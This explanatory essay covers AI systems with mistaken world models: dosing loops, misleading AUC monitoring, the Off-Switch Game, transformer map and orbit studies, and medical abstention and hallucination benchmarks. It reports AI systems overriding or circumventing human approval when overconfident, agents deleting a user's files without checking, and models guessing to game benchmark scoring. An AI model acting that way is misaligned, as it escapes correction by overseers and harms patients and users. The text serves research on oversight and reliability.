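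The system starts at 10 mg and observes an improvement of 104 points. It attributes 20 of these to natural recovery and 84 to the drug, or 8.4 points per milligram. At that rate the best dose appears to be 8.4 mg, so the system lowers the dose. If it keeps updating its estimate from the latest patients, it settles at 8 mg. Patients then improve by 84 points, exactly as the model predicts (20 + 8 × 8), so each new group seems to confirm the model even though the error leaves patients 2 points worse off.

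The same error does far more harm if the system starts cautiously at 1 mg. Patients then improve by 14 points, fewer than the 20 the system expected with no drug. It concludes that the drug is harmful and stops prescribing it, so the net improvement falls to 4 points instead of 54. Untreated patients do worse than the model predicts, but the system can revise only its estimate of the drug's effect, and these patients provide no information about that effect.

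An agent can also be stuck with a false belief even if its model could represent the truth. In what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, an agent's beliefs have to be right only about what its actions reveal. The rule that denied ECMO to patients who were predicted to have a poor chance of survival could stay wrong this way.

Even a far-sighted system has a reason to experiment only if it expects to learn something. Once the dosing system is certain that the drug adds 8 points per milligram, it expects to learn nothing from trying 10 mg again. Esponda and Pouzo prove a more general version of this. If a far-sighted agent's behaviour settles down, and the hypotheses that fit best make the same predictions about the actions it takes, then those actions also look best to it in the short term.

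A wrong model can keep an agent switching between choices instead of settling on one mistake. Esponda and Pouzo also consider a seller who can charge 2 or 10 and would always earn more at 2, but whose model cannot fit the sales at both prices. Data from each price make the other look better, so the seller never settles on either.

Monitoring a model's accuracy can make matters worse, as a radiotherapy example from van Amsterdam and colleagues shows. The figures here are invented. Suppose a cancer centre treats 200 dying patients, half with slow-growing tumours and half with fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. Radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours, but without it only 20 of the patients with fast-growing tumours would survive that long.

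The centre now gives radiotherapy only to patients with a good predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. Twenty more patients die within six months, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC cannot fall if there are two kinds of patient whom the centre previously treated alike, the treatment never harms anyone, and only patients with a good predicted outcome now receive it.

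A helpful model can look worse after a hospital starts using it. Suppose that, without preventive treatment, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 20 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks. A model identifies the high-risk patients, and doctors give them a drug that halves their risk, so 20 people in each group have heart attacks. Using the model prevented 20 heart attacks, but its AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. A hospital that judged models by their AUC would therefore drop this model and keep the one that killed patients.

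Exploration can expose errors of this kind. Suppose the dosing system gives 4 mg to some randomly chosen patients and 12 mg to others, and the two groups improve by 44 and 124 points. The extra 8 mg adds 80 points, which gives the true effect of 10 points per milligram without any assumption about natural recovery. But someone has to be willing to change the model. If the system still assumes 20 points of natural recovery, its best fit to the two groups is 8.4 points per milligram, and it will go back to giving too little.

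Exploration can also harm patients. Counting side effects, the patients on 4 mg are 16 points worse off than they would have been on 8 mg. That harm might be acceptable for a mild illness, especially if the results help many later patients. But when the worst outcome is death, a hospital may have no acceptable way to try the action that would show the model is wrong.

### When a wrong model ends deference to people

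A doctor who knows the patients might catch the error without an experiment, if the system lets her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent would want to let a person correct it. A robot is trying to do what is best for a person but is unsure whether a planned action would be good for her. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

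If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could help or harm. Suppose an AI system estimates an 80% chance that withdrawing a drug would save 10 lives and a 20% chance that it would cost 10. Acting at once saves 6 lives on average. Asking an infallible doctor saves 8, because she blocks the withdrawal whenever it would do harm.

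If the doctor is wrong 10% of the time, asking her saves 7 lives on average, which is still better than acting at once. But if the system is 99% sure that withdrawal is right, it expects to save 9.8 lives by acting and only 8.9 by asking. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the system defers only if it thinks it is more likely than the doctor to be wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the case where the robot's belief about the value of the action is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

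Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here U is the action's value to the person and π(U) is the probability that she allows it. The slope π′ measures how well she tells good actions from bad ones, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term disappears as the robot's uncertainty does, leaving only the loss from being overruled by someone who may be mistaken.

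Later analyses also take human error into account. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that the robot cannot always trust the person to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. The paper recommends against building AI systems on machine-learning models that don't account for uncertainty.

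This work is mainly about uncertainty over what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add in a footnote that even a robot that knew exactly what a person wants might lack an important fact that she knows, and choose an action she knows to be disastrous. In the robot's calculation, false certainty about a fact can make it sure that the action is good, just as false certainty about a preference can.

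The drug model that omitted severity shows how this could happen. Its estimate that treatment raises the risk of death was so precise that, taken at face value, it implies a less than one-in-a-trillion chance that treatment lowers the risk. No doctor is that reliable, so a system that accepted the estimate would withdraw the drug without consulting the doctors, who would know that the treated patients had been sicker.

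Watching the doctors for longer may not help. Suppose the system tries to work out why they keep prescribing the drug but considers only habit and pressure from patients, when the real reason is severity. By Berk's result, it could become certain of whichever explanation fits better. If that is habit, it would then treat a doctor's objection as one more example of habit.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend that designers represent a system's uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. But designers may not know which facts the model lacks. They could instead cap the system's confidence, say at 85%, to allow for unknown omissions. The system in the fallible-doctor example would then always ask the doctor, but the doctor would block a tenth of its good decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that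 encouraging deference has a larger downside when the robot has more actions to choose from.

Designers can also require a doctor's approval whatever the system calculates. This is probably safer than relying on the system's own estimate of its uncertainty. But if the system is certain that it is right and expects the doctor to make mistakes, it still stands to gain by getting around the rule.

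## Experiments in which the true rules are known

Several research groups have trained networks on a street map, a board game or simulated planets, because they know every rule in these settings. This lets them test whether a network predicts well because it has learned the rules or because it has learned something that only works on familiar examples. Researchers can't test a medical model this way, because no complete account of its patients exists.

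### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to give directions in Manhattan. Each training example was an origin, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "south-west". The networks learned to predict the next move and were never given the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network trained on shortest routes, another on random walks, and a third, the "traffic" network, on routes that were shortest after the researchers had randomly altered the distances.

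On new trips, all three networks produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. The shortest-route network found the shortest possible route 97% of the time. Almost every move was legal.

But legal moves can be easy to find. In a hypothetical version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, a move is legal unless the column is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

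Vafa and colleagues therefore devised two harder tests. The first checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The second checks whether, when two routes lead to different places, it accepts some continuations after one route and not the other. The random-walk network failed about half of the comparisons in the first test but was almost perfect on the second. The shortest-route network failed 90% of the comparisons in the first test, and in the second it identified only 20% of the continuations that were legal from one place and not from the other.

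The researchers also tried to rebuild the map implied by each network's routes. They used real streets wherever possible and added a new one only when a route made a move that was impossible on the real map. Even the random-walk network's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. The researchers then took correct routes and introduced random errors at the same rate as the network's. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional random errors could not explain the result.

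They then forced the networks to take detours, by replacing some of their moves with other legal moves chosen at random.

| Share of moves replaced | Valid routes, shortest-route network | Valid routes, random-walk network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

When the researchers chose the legal move that the network ranked lowest, the random-walk network's figure at 75% fell to 51%.

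The training data probably explain most of the difference between the two networks. A shortest route never contains a wrong turn, so the shortest-route network had no examples of how to recover from one. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. They tested two existing networks, one trained on championship games and the other on artificially generated games. Both played legally when none of the moves were replaced. When 10% of the moves were replaced at random, the championship network completed a legal game 5% of the time and the other network 97%.

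Health records resemble championship games in this respect, since doctors seldom try a treatment they expect to fail. A network trained on their decisions may do well when patients get the usual care but do poorly after an unusual step.

### Predicting orbits and predicting forces

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained those ellipses by a force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², which also applies to problems beyond orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a network trained to predict planets' positions would learn anything like Newton's law.

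The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens (the units in which a transformer reads its data). Its predictions of the planets' positions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions (an R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned the transformer, or trained it further on a new task, to predict the strength of the gravitational force on each planet.

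To find out what law these predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, which searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Five random samples of the predictions gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance between the planet and the sun. A simple nearest-neighbour method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples.

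That comparison puts the network at a slight disadvantage. Light and heavy planets follow almost the same orbit around a much heavier sun, so a planet's path reveals almost nothing about its mass, which is needed to calculate the force. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including the true force at two moments from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a version on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements reveal the masses, but the resulting formula was still meaningless.

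They conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the network doesn't apply Newton's law. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and if its errors follow no formula, the search will probably fit a different meaningless formula to each sample.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity that a network could derive from a correct model of the solar system. Vafa and colleagues wanted a more general test, and they based it on inductive bias, a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the data allow both. If a network has learned to represent the Othello board, it should find it natural to learn new facts about boards. The test, which they call an inductive bias probe, works like this for Othello:

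1. Assign each board position a random label, 0 or 1. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and they then share a label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 sequences of moves with their labels.
3. Record the labels that this copy predicts for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. Compare the copies' predictions for pairs of sequences.

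Because the labels are random, there is no right answer for a position that the copy hasn't seen. The probe therefore ignores accuracy and measures whether the predictions depend on the board. If m(x) is the predicted label for a sequence x, the two measures are

R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′) | same board )

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) | different boards )

R-IB measures how consistently the network treats sequences that lead to the same board position. D-IB measures how well it distinguishes different positions. The probe needs both because a network that always predicts 0 would get a perfect R-IB score without distinguishing any positions. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

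Researchers first trained a transformer on Othello games until 99.9% of its top-ranked moves were legal. It scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards, while the same transformer without Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. In four other types of network, training on the game raised the first score but lowered the second.

The trained networks seemed to group boards by their legal next moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing two boards was 0.46 when they had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they didn't. This grouping makes sense because the networks were trained only to predict the next move. However, two boards that allow the same moves can still differ in who is winning.

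Yet the trained networks had learned a good deal about the board. When the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the transformer that had never trained on Othello. So a network with a poor score on the probe won't necessarily be bad at every new task involving the board. Across the five types of network, better probe scores went with better performance on three such tasks, though five is a small sample for a correlation.

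For the orbit network, Vafa and colleagues used a version of the probe that handles continuous quantities. They fine-tuned the network on simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The fine-tuned network often made similar predictions for very different situations and different predictions for similar ones.

### Why the orbit network missed the force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the failure came from how the researchers set up the network. It identifies three problems and proposes a remedy for each.

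The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own code. The codes started out random, so at first nothing in them showed that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501. Even after the network had trained on 20 billion tokens, the best linear formula for reading positions from the codes had an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurry clusters. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly compute distances, let alone forces. In small networks, halving the number of bins removed about 60% of the error in the learned map, and doubling the data removed slightly less.

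Another option is to drop the bins and give the network ordinary numbers, but then its errors build up from one prediction to the next, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. Liu and colleagues largely fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs.

Even then, the network represented the force only roughly when it could see the last 100 positions. Linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to a network's internal activity, recovered the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 but the force with only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues limited the network to the last two positions, the figures were roughly reversed. The reason is that, over a short time step Δt,

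next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

A network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration, which is proportional to the force, while a network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

The network with the longer history made better predictions, so a developer choosing between the two networks by accuracy would have picked the one that represented the force less well.

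This work shows that transformers can represent something close to Newtonian force, but it is a limited reply for two reasons. First, a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. The formula above makes the force close to a weighted sum of three positions, so a probe might recover it from any network that represents those positions precisely. Second, and more seriously, Liu and colleagues chose a history of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Researchers studying a poorly understood disease would not know which restriction to impose.

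### A good map and a lost position

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, a reply to the street-map result, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map of Manhattan inside the random-walk network. They could read the network's current position from its internal activity with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. For 99.4% of intersections, the network's representation of the intersection also contained exactly the right set of legal moves. Given an intersection and a move, a linear probe identified the next intersection 89% of the time.

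The network also uses this map. Beckmann and colleagues edited its activity to replace the code for its actual intersection with the code for another one. In 93% of 200 tests, its next move was right for that other intersection. When they inserted the codes of random intersections instead, the figure was 8%.

The proposed explanation for the illegal moves is interference. The network stores codes for more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its internal space, so the codes overlap. The signal for the true position is usually strong enough to determine the move. When that signal weakens and the background noise rises, the network can respond to the wrong intersection and make a move that would have been legal there.

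The network makes illegal moves mainly on trips unlike those in training. The typical training trip started 9 moves from its destination, while the trips that Vafa and colleagues used to rebuild the map typically started 32 moves away. On 8.5% of these long trips, the network made an illegal move. More than half of these failures occurred after at least 60 moves, with at least 20 still to go, a combination found in only 0.1% of positions in training trips. When the researchers forced frequent detours, the network made an illegal move on 25.6% of trips.

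Interference may also explain why the rebuilt map looked so strange. Moves that belong to a different intersection are not random errors, so the map with random errors was not a fair comparison. The same-place test had a similar weakness. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, and the network had the right position at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The failures came from later mistakes in the long continuations.

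They also see some benefit in grouping places by their legal moves, which counted against the Othello networks in the inductive bias probe. If the network confuses two intersections that allow the same moves, its next move will still be legal, and it often recovers its correct position soon afterwards.

The researchers also reinforced the network's code for the correct position after every move. The share of long trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, while the share of detour trips that succeeded rose from 63% to only 72%. Losing track of position seems to cause much of the network's trouble, but perhaps not all of it. The fix also required someone outside the network to know its true position.

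The reply doesn't answer the criticism of the other two networks. Using the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position at only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-route network and 17.1% in the traffic network. A different probe read the shortest-route network's position correctly 92% of the time, but editing the position along the directions this probe found produced the intended move in only about a fifth of cases. The network contained the information but seems to have made little use of it in that form. Both networks almost never completed a trip with frequent detours.

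The two networks both gave valid directions 99% of the time but failed for different reasons. The shortest-route network had no usable map of the whole city. The random-walk network had a good map but lost its place in unfamiliar conditions. A developer who tested the networks only on ordinary routes would have approved both. One who also checked for an internal map would still have approved the random-walk network, without establishing that it was safe to rely on during a long series of detours. This is consistent with the theorems on competent agents, which show that competence implies an accurate model but not the converse.

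### From small networks to large ones

These networks are tiny by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and each was trained on a single kind of data. A frontier system was trained on information about gravity and street maps in many forms, and it may be able to write a program that calculates a force instead of predicting it directly. The orbit experiment therefore doesn't show that such a system cannot learn physics.

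Size alone may not remove the problem, however. Beckmann and colleagues also examined a random-walk network that was a quarter as wide as the original. Its map was about as good as the larger network's, and it made illegal moves on 3.3% of long trips, compared with 8.5% for the larger one. The smaller network had trained on six times as much data, counting repeats, which may explain its lower rate of illegal moves.

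Direct evidence about general language models is limited. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave several of them puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, solved every puzzle that had a single solution. The researchers then gave it pairs of clue sets that allowed exactly the same seating arrangements, and asked about up to five further statements. In 79% of cases, GPT-4 accepted at least one statement after one set of clues but rejected the same statement after the other.

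The 2025 orbit paper includes a small test of three newer models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Vafa and colleagues gave each model 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, along with the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values without saying that they were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although all three models had been trained on plenty of text about Newton's law. This suggests that a model may not recognise when to use a law, even if the law is in its training data. But the test covered only five solar systems, and language models have improved considerably since then.

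The map experiment was easier than medicine in one respect, because its data contained the necessary information. A starting point and a list of moves determine exactly where the taxi is, and the random walks covered the city well enough for a network to learn nearly all of it. Failures occurred despite this, and they can occur in a medical system too. A medical system may also lack a fact, such as the severity of an illness, that no amount of training on its records would supply.

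## Tests of whether language models notice missing knowledge

A system that lacks a fact can still avoid harm if it notices the gap and asks. Language models could do this more easily than the networks in the map and planet experiments, because they can reply with a question. To test whether they do, researchers take a question with a known answer, remove important information, and see how the model responds.

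### Removing a fact from the question

If a vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, nobody can work out the dose without the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a collection of 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions lack a key fact. Others have a false premise, concern events after the model's training, or have no agreed answer.

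The researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. They counted a reply as an abstention if it declined to answer, expressed doubt or pointed out the problem. Another language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Some models abstained on nearly all the questions in one set about famous unknowns. On MediQ, a set of medical questions that withholds details about the patient, abstention fell to almost zero. Size made little difference, since Llama 3.1 did about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

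Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason step by step made the problem worse. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They abstained less even in mathematics, where reasoning training helps most. When the researchers deleted everything in a problem except the final question, the reasoning models often invented the missing details and solved the resulting problem. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy but not its abstention.

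A prompt describing when a model shouldn't answer increased abstention without causing many more needless refusals. So at least part of the failure comes from default behaviour, which an instruction can change.

A medical test by Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, separates the effect of missing information from the effect of being allowed to abstain. It uses multiple-choice questions in four versions: the original, one with key details removed, one with an added option to abstain, and one with both changes. The researchers measured uncertainty by conformal prediction, which turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible answers. In one variant, the set for a question x is

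C(x) = { y : f(y | x) ≥ 1 − q }

where f(y | x) is the probability the model gives to answer y. The researchers chose q on 30% of the questions, so that the set should contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, and then applied it to the rest. If the cut-off 1 − q is 0.2, for example, and a model gives four options probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, the set contains two answers. A larger set means more uncertainty.

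The models' answer sets generally grew less when key clinical details were removed than when an option to abstain was added. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the added option is itself one more answer a set can contain. GPT-4.1-mini also chose which details to remove, so some questions may still have been answerable. But a doctor who lost the decisive test result would probably become much less sure, whatever answers she could choose from.

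### Removing the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams, and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". They left the patient's details unchanged. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of the questions.

All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. The other three each answered 18 to 25 fewer questions correctly. Because the medical reasoning needed for each question hadn't changed, Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on familiar patterns.

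That is plausible, but there are other explanations. "None of the other answers" may rarely be correct in the exams that models learn from. Exam questions also tend to ask for the best option, so a model might pick the least bad remaining one. With only 68 questions, the estimates are also rough.

Deleting the right diagnosis from a list of options is artificial, because real patients don't come with such a list. The nearest real case is a patient whose disease the doctor hasn't considered. Missing a possibility is one way for a world model to be incomplete, and a model that always picks from the list would be dangerous in such a case.

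*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark that also removes the right answer but offers the option "I abstain". Models almost never choose it, even though the instructions present the choice as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. So the unusual wording of one option can't be the only reason models fail to abstain.

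Different tests may measure different abilities. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) makes this argument about MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 medical questions that earlier researchers had used to argue that language models lack the self-knowledge needed for reliable medical reasoning. The preprint re-examines the test with gpt-4.1-nano and gpt-5.5, and distinguishes being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, noticing that the right option is missing, recognising a question with no known answer, and declining to answer. A model could be good at one and bad at another, so a single score for "knowing what it doesn't know" could mislead a hospital.

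### Asking for the missing fact

In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let three recent models give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact, or pass the case to a clinician. They used 50 synthetic cases covering 49 conditions and showed the models each case with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its evidence, which made 200 situations. They didn't tell the models how much evidence was hidden. A model that asked for a fact saw a list of the hidden questions, chose one, received the answer, and then had to give a diagnosis or pass the case to a clinician.

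In 137 of the 200 situations, at least two of the models chose different actions. With a quarter of the evidence, Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more in 80% of cases. With all the evidence, it still asked for more in half the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT 5.6 Terra. Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had three-quarters of the evidence.

Some current models hold back when information is missing, at least if the prompt offers them that choice. Judging which model behaved best is harder, because each case has a correct diagnosis but no correct point at which to request more information. Even Qwen's requests for facts that didn't exist weren't clearly mistakes, since Qwen couldn't determine that the record was complete.

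Yang and Wu also ran Qwen on the same 200 situations with only two choices, to diagnose or abstain. Their percentages translate into these counts:

| Qwen's choices | Right diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | No diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnose or abstain | 105 | 32 | 63 |
| Diagnose, ask or defer | 78 | 30 | 92 |

Adding the extra choices led to 27 fewer right diagnoses and only two fewer wrong ones. Wrong diagnoses fell by seven when the evidence was complete, so they must have risen by five when it was incomplete. That increase is small and could be chance, but one would want a model that can ask for missing facts to make fewer wrong diagnoses in those cases.

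Letting Qwen choose which fact to ask for didn't clearly help either. In 105 cases, Qwen asked for a fact that was available, and Yang and Wu compared that fact with one drawn at random from the same list. Qwen made 71 diagnoses after seeing the fact it chose, 46 of them correct, and 60 after seeing the random fact, 40 of them correct. The chosen facts seem to have led Qwen to diagnose more often without making its diagnoses more reliable, though even the increase in diagnoses may be due to chance.

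Excessive caution can also hurt patients. Each of the 92 situations without a diagnosis would need someone's time, and a patient who waits for an unnecessary test may get worse. Avoiding a few serious errors may justify the extra work and delay if a clinician is available within minutes, but the justification is much weaker where there is no clinician to defer to.

These results come from a small test with synthetic patients. Yang and Wu ran GPT with reasoning switched off, and neither the GPT model nor the Gemini model is its developer's most capable. The task is also easier than real medicine because the model is given a list of the hidden questions, which identifies the facts it is missing.

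Newer tests remove that help. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), the model can request information in its own words up to six times, and a fixed program searches the hidden record for a matching fact. *KlinikeBench* (2026) contains 333 tasks written by clinicians. Another language model plays the patient, and the tested model must take a history and order tests before it makes a diagnosis. This is closer to clinical practice, where patients may not mention important facts unless asked. But even these cases contain only the facts that their writers thought to include.

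The start of a consultation is probably the hardest part, because the doctor knows least about the patient then. Rao and colleagues tested 21 models in a 2026 paper. They found that the models' reasoning was still limited at the initial diagnosis, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation for these failures. It explains separately why hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, arise and why they persist.

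Hallucinations arise because a model first learns to imitate a large body of text, and some facts in that text follow no pattern. Nobody can deduce a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. If many birthdays appear in the text only once, many others probably don't appear at all. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once. If that share is 20%, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

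A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it admits ignorance and about 70 if it guesses, so a developer who trains a model to do well on such tests will train it to guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

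They propose to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and "I don't know" earns 0, a model with confidence p can expect

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

points from answering. With a penalty of 3 this is 4p − 3, which is positive only if p is above 75%. The model in the example would now score 60 by admitting ignorance and about −20 by guessing. In general, a threshold of t requires a penalty of t/(1 − t). (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

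In medicine, failing to answer can also cause harm, so the confidence threshold for answering should sometimes be lower. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and no answer loses c points, then answering has the higher expected score whenever the probability of being correct exceeds (λ − c)/(1 + λ). With λ = 3, raising c from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harms, but consider this impractical because the harms depend on the problem and the user.

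Some evidence supports their account. Kirichenko and colleagues examined models saved at different stages of training and found that abstention got worse after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. But on questions that lacked a key fact, abstention had already dropped sharply in an earlier stage, when the model was learning to imitate example answers. They suspect that those examples included few questions with missing facts. If so, developers will need to train models on examples of good replies to incomplete questions as well as change the grading.

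More seriously, the scoring rule works only if a model's confidence falls when it lacks a fact. The drug model that omitted severity gave a false conclusion a probability close to 1, so it would have answered under any realistic penalty.

Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, is therefore important. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results from 2023 in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, and note that this training can upset calibration. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) finds that the reliability of a model's uncertainty depends on the clinical specialty and the type of question, which suggests that a single calibration score is not enough to describe a model.

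A model that is well calibrated on questions containing all the necessary facts may be poorly calibrated when some are missing. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* describes a typical test, in which six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each answered 2,000 medical exam questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Suppose a model is 80% confident on such questions and right 80% of the time. If the decisive symptom were removed from each question, its accuracy might fall to 40% while its confidence stayed at 80%. The original test would not detect this problem, because exam writers include the facts needed to answer each question.

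### Knowing without saying, and knowing without acting

A model can notice that a question is missing something and still give a confident wrong answer. Kirichenko and colleagues also examined the text that reasoning models produce before their final answers, and found that it expressed doubt more often than the answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it.

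The remedy in such cases is for the model to report its doubt rather than acquire more knowledge. But it isn't always clear which case applies. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning text as abstentions, more of the abstentions were on answerable questions. This was especially true of s1.1, whose developers had encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. A model that doubts everything will also doubt the unanswerable questions, even if it hasn't noticed that they differ from the rest.

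A system that takes actions can also fail by recognising a danger in conversation and then ignoring it while carrying out a task. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, using 328 simulated cases in which an agent had done something risky. In one type of case, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help and the agent deletes files without checking whether they are important.

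The researchers tested nine models, mostly from 2024, in three ways. First, they described the situation and the action in general terms and asked whether the action was risky. The models answered yes more than 98% of the time. Next, they showed each model the full record of the agent's actions, and the models identified the risk in 60% to 88% of cases. Finally, they put each model in the agent's position just before the risky step and let it continue. The models acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases.

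The gap between the first two results may be smaller than it looks, because every case was risky and a model that called everything risky would have scored 100% on both tests. The last test was also strict, since an agent passed only if another language model gave its action the highest safety score. Even so, models avoided risks far less often than they recognised them, and more capable models showed no clear improvement.

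The agents had access to much of the relevant knowledge. A prompt with safety guidelines raised DeepSeek-R1's rate of safe action from 16% to 69%, but Llama-3.1-70B's only from 5% to 17%. When a second copy of the same model checked each proposed action, the rates rose to 78% and 45%. The copy had no more knowledge than the agent, but its only task was to look for risks.

In the disk example, the agent doesn't know whether the files matter. If asked, it would say that deleting files without checking them is dangerous, and it could open them or ask the user. But nothing prompts it to check before deleting them, and a larger model or a more complete training set won't necessarily change that.

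## Tests on patient records and medical images

Researchers who remove a fact from an exam question know what is missing, but nobody knows everything that is missing from real medical data. Researchers can still train a model on real records or images and examine what it learned. Some models have turned out to rely on how hospitals treat patients and keep records, so their predictions can be accurate but unsafe to act on. The danger grows as a model's output gets closer to a decision, for example when it recommends a dose instead of estimating a risk.

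### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh planned to predict each pneumonia patient's risk of death, admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models trained on 9,847 patients and tested on another 4,352. The models included a neural network, a program that learned if-then rules, and logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors. For each of seven models, at most two of the roughly 435 patients it rated safest died.

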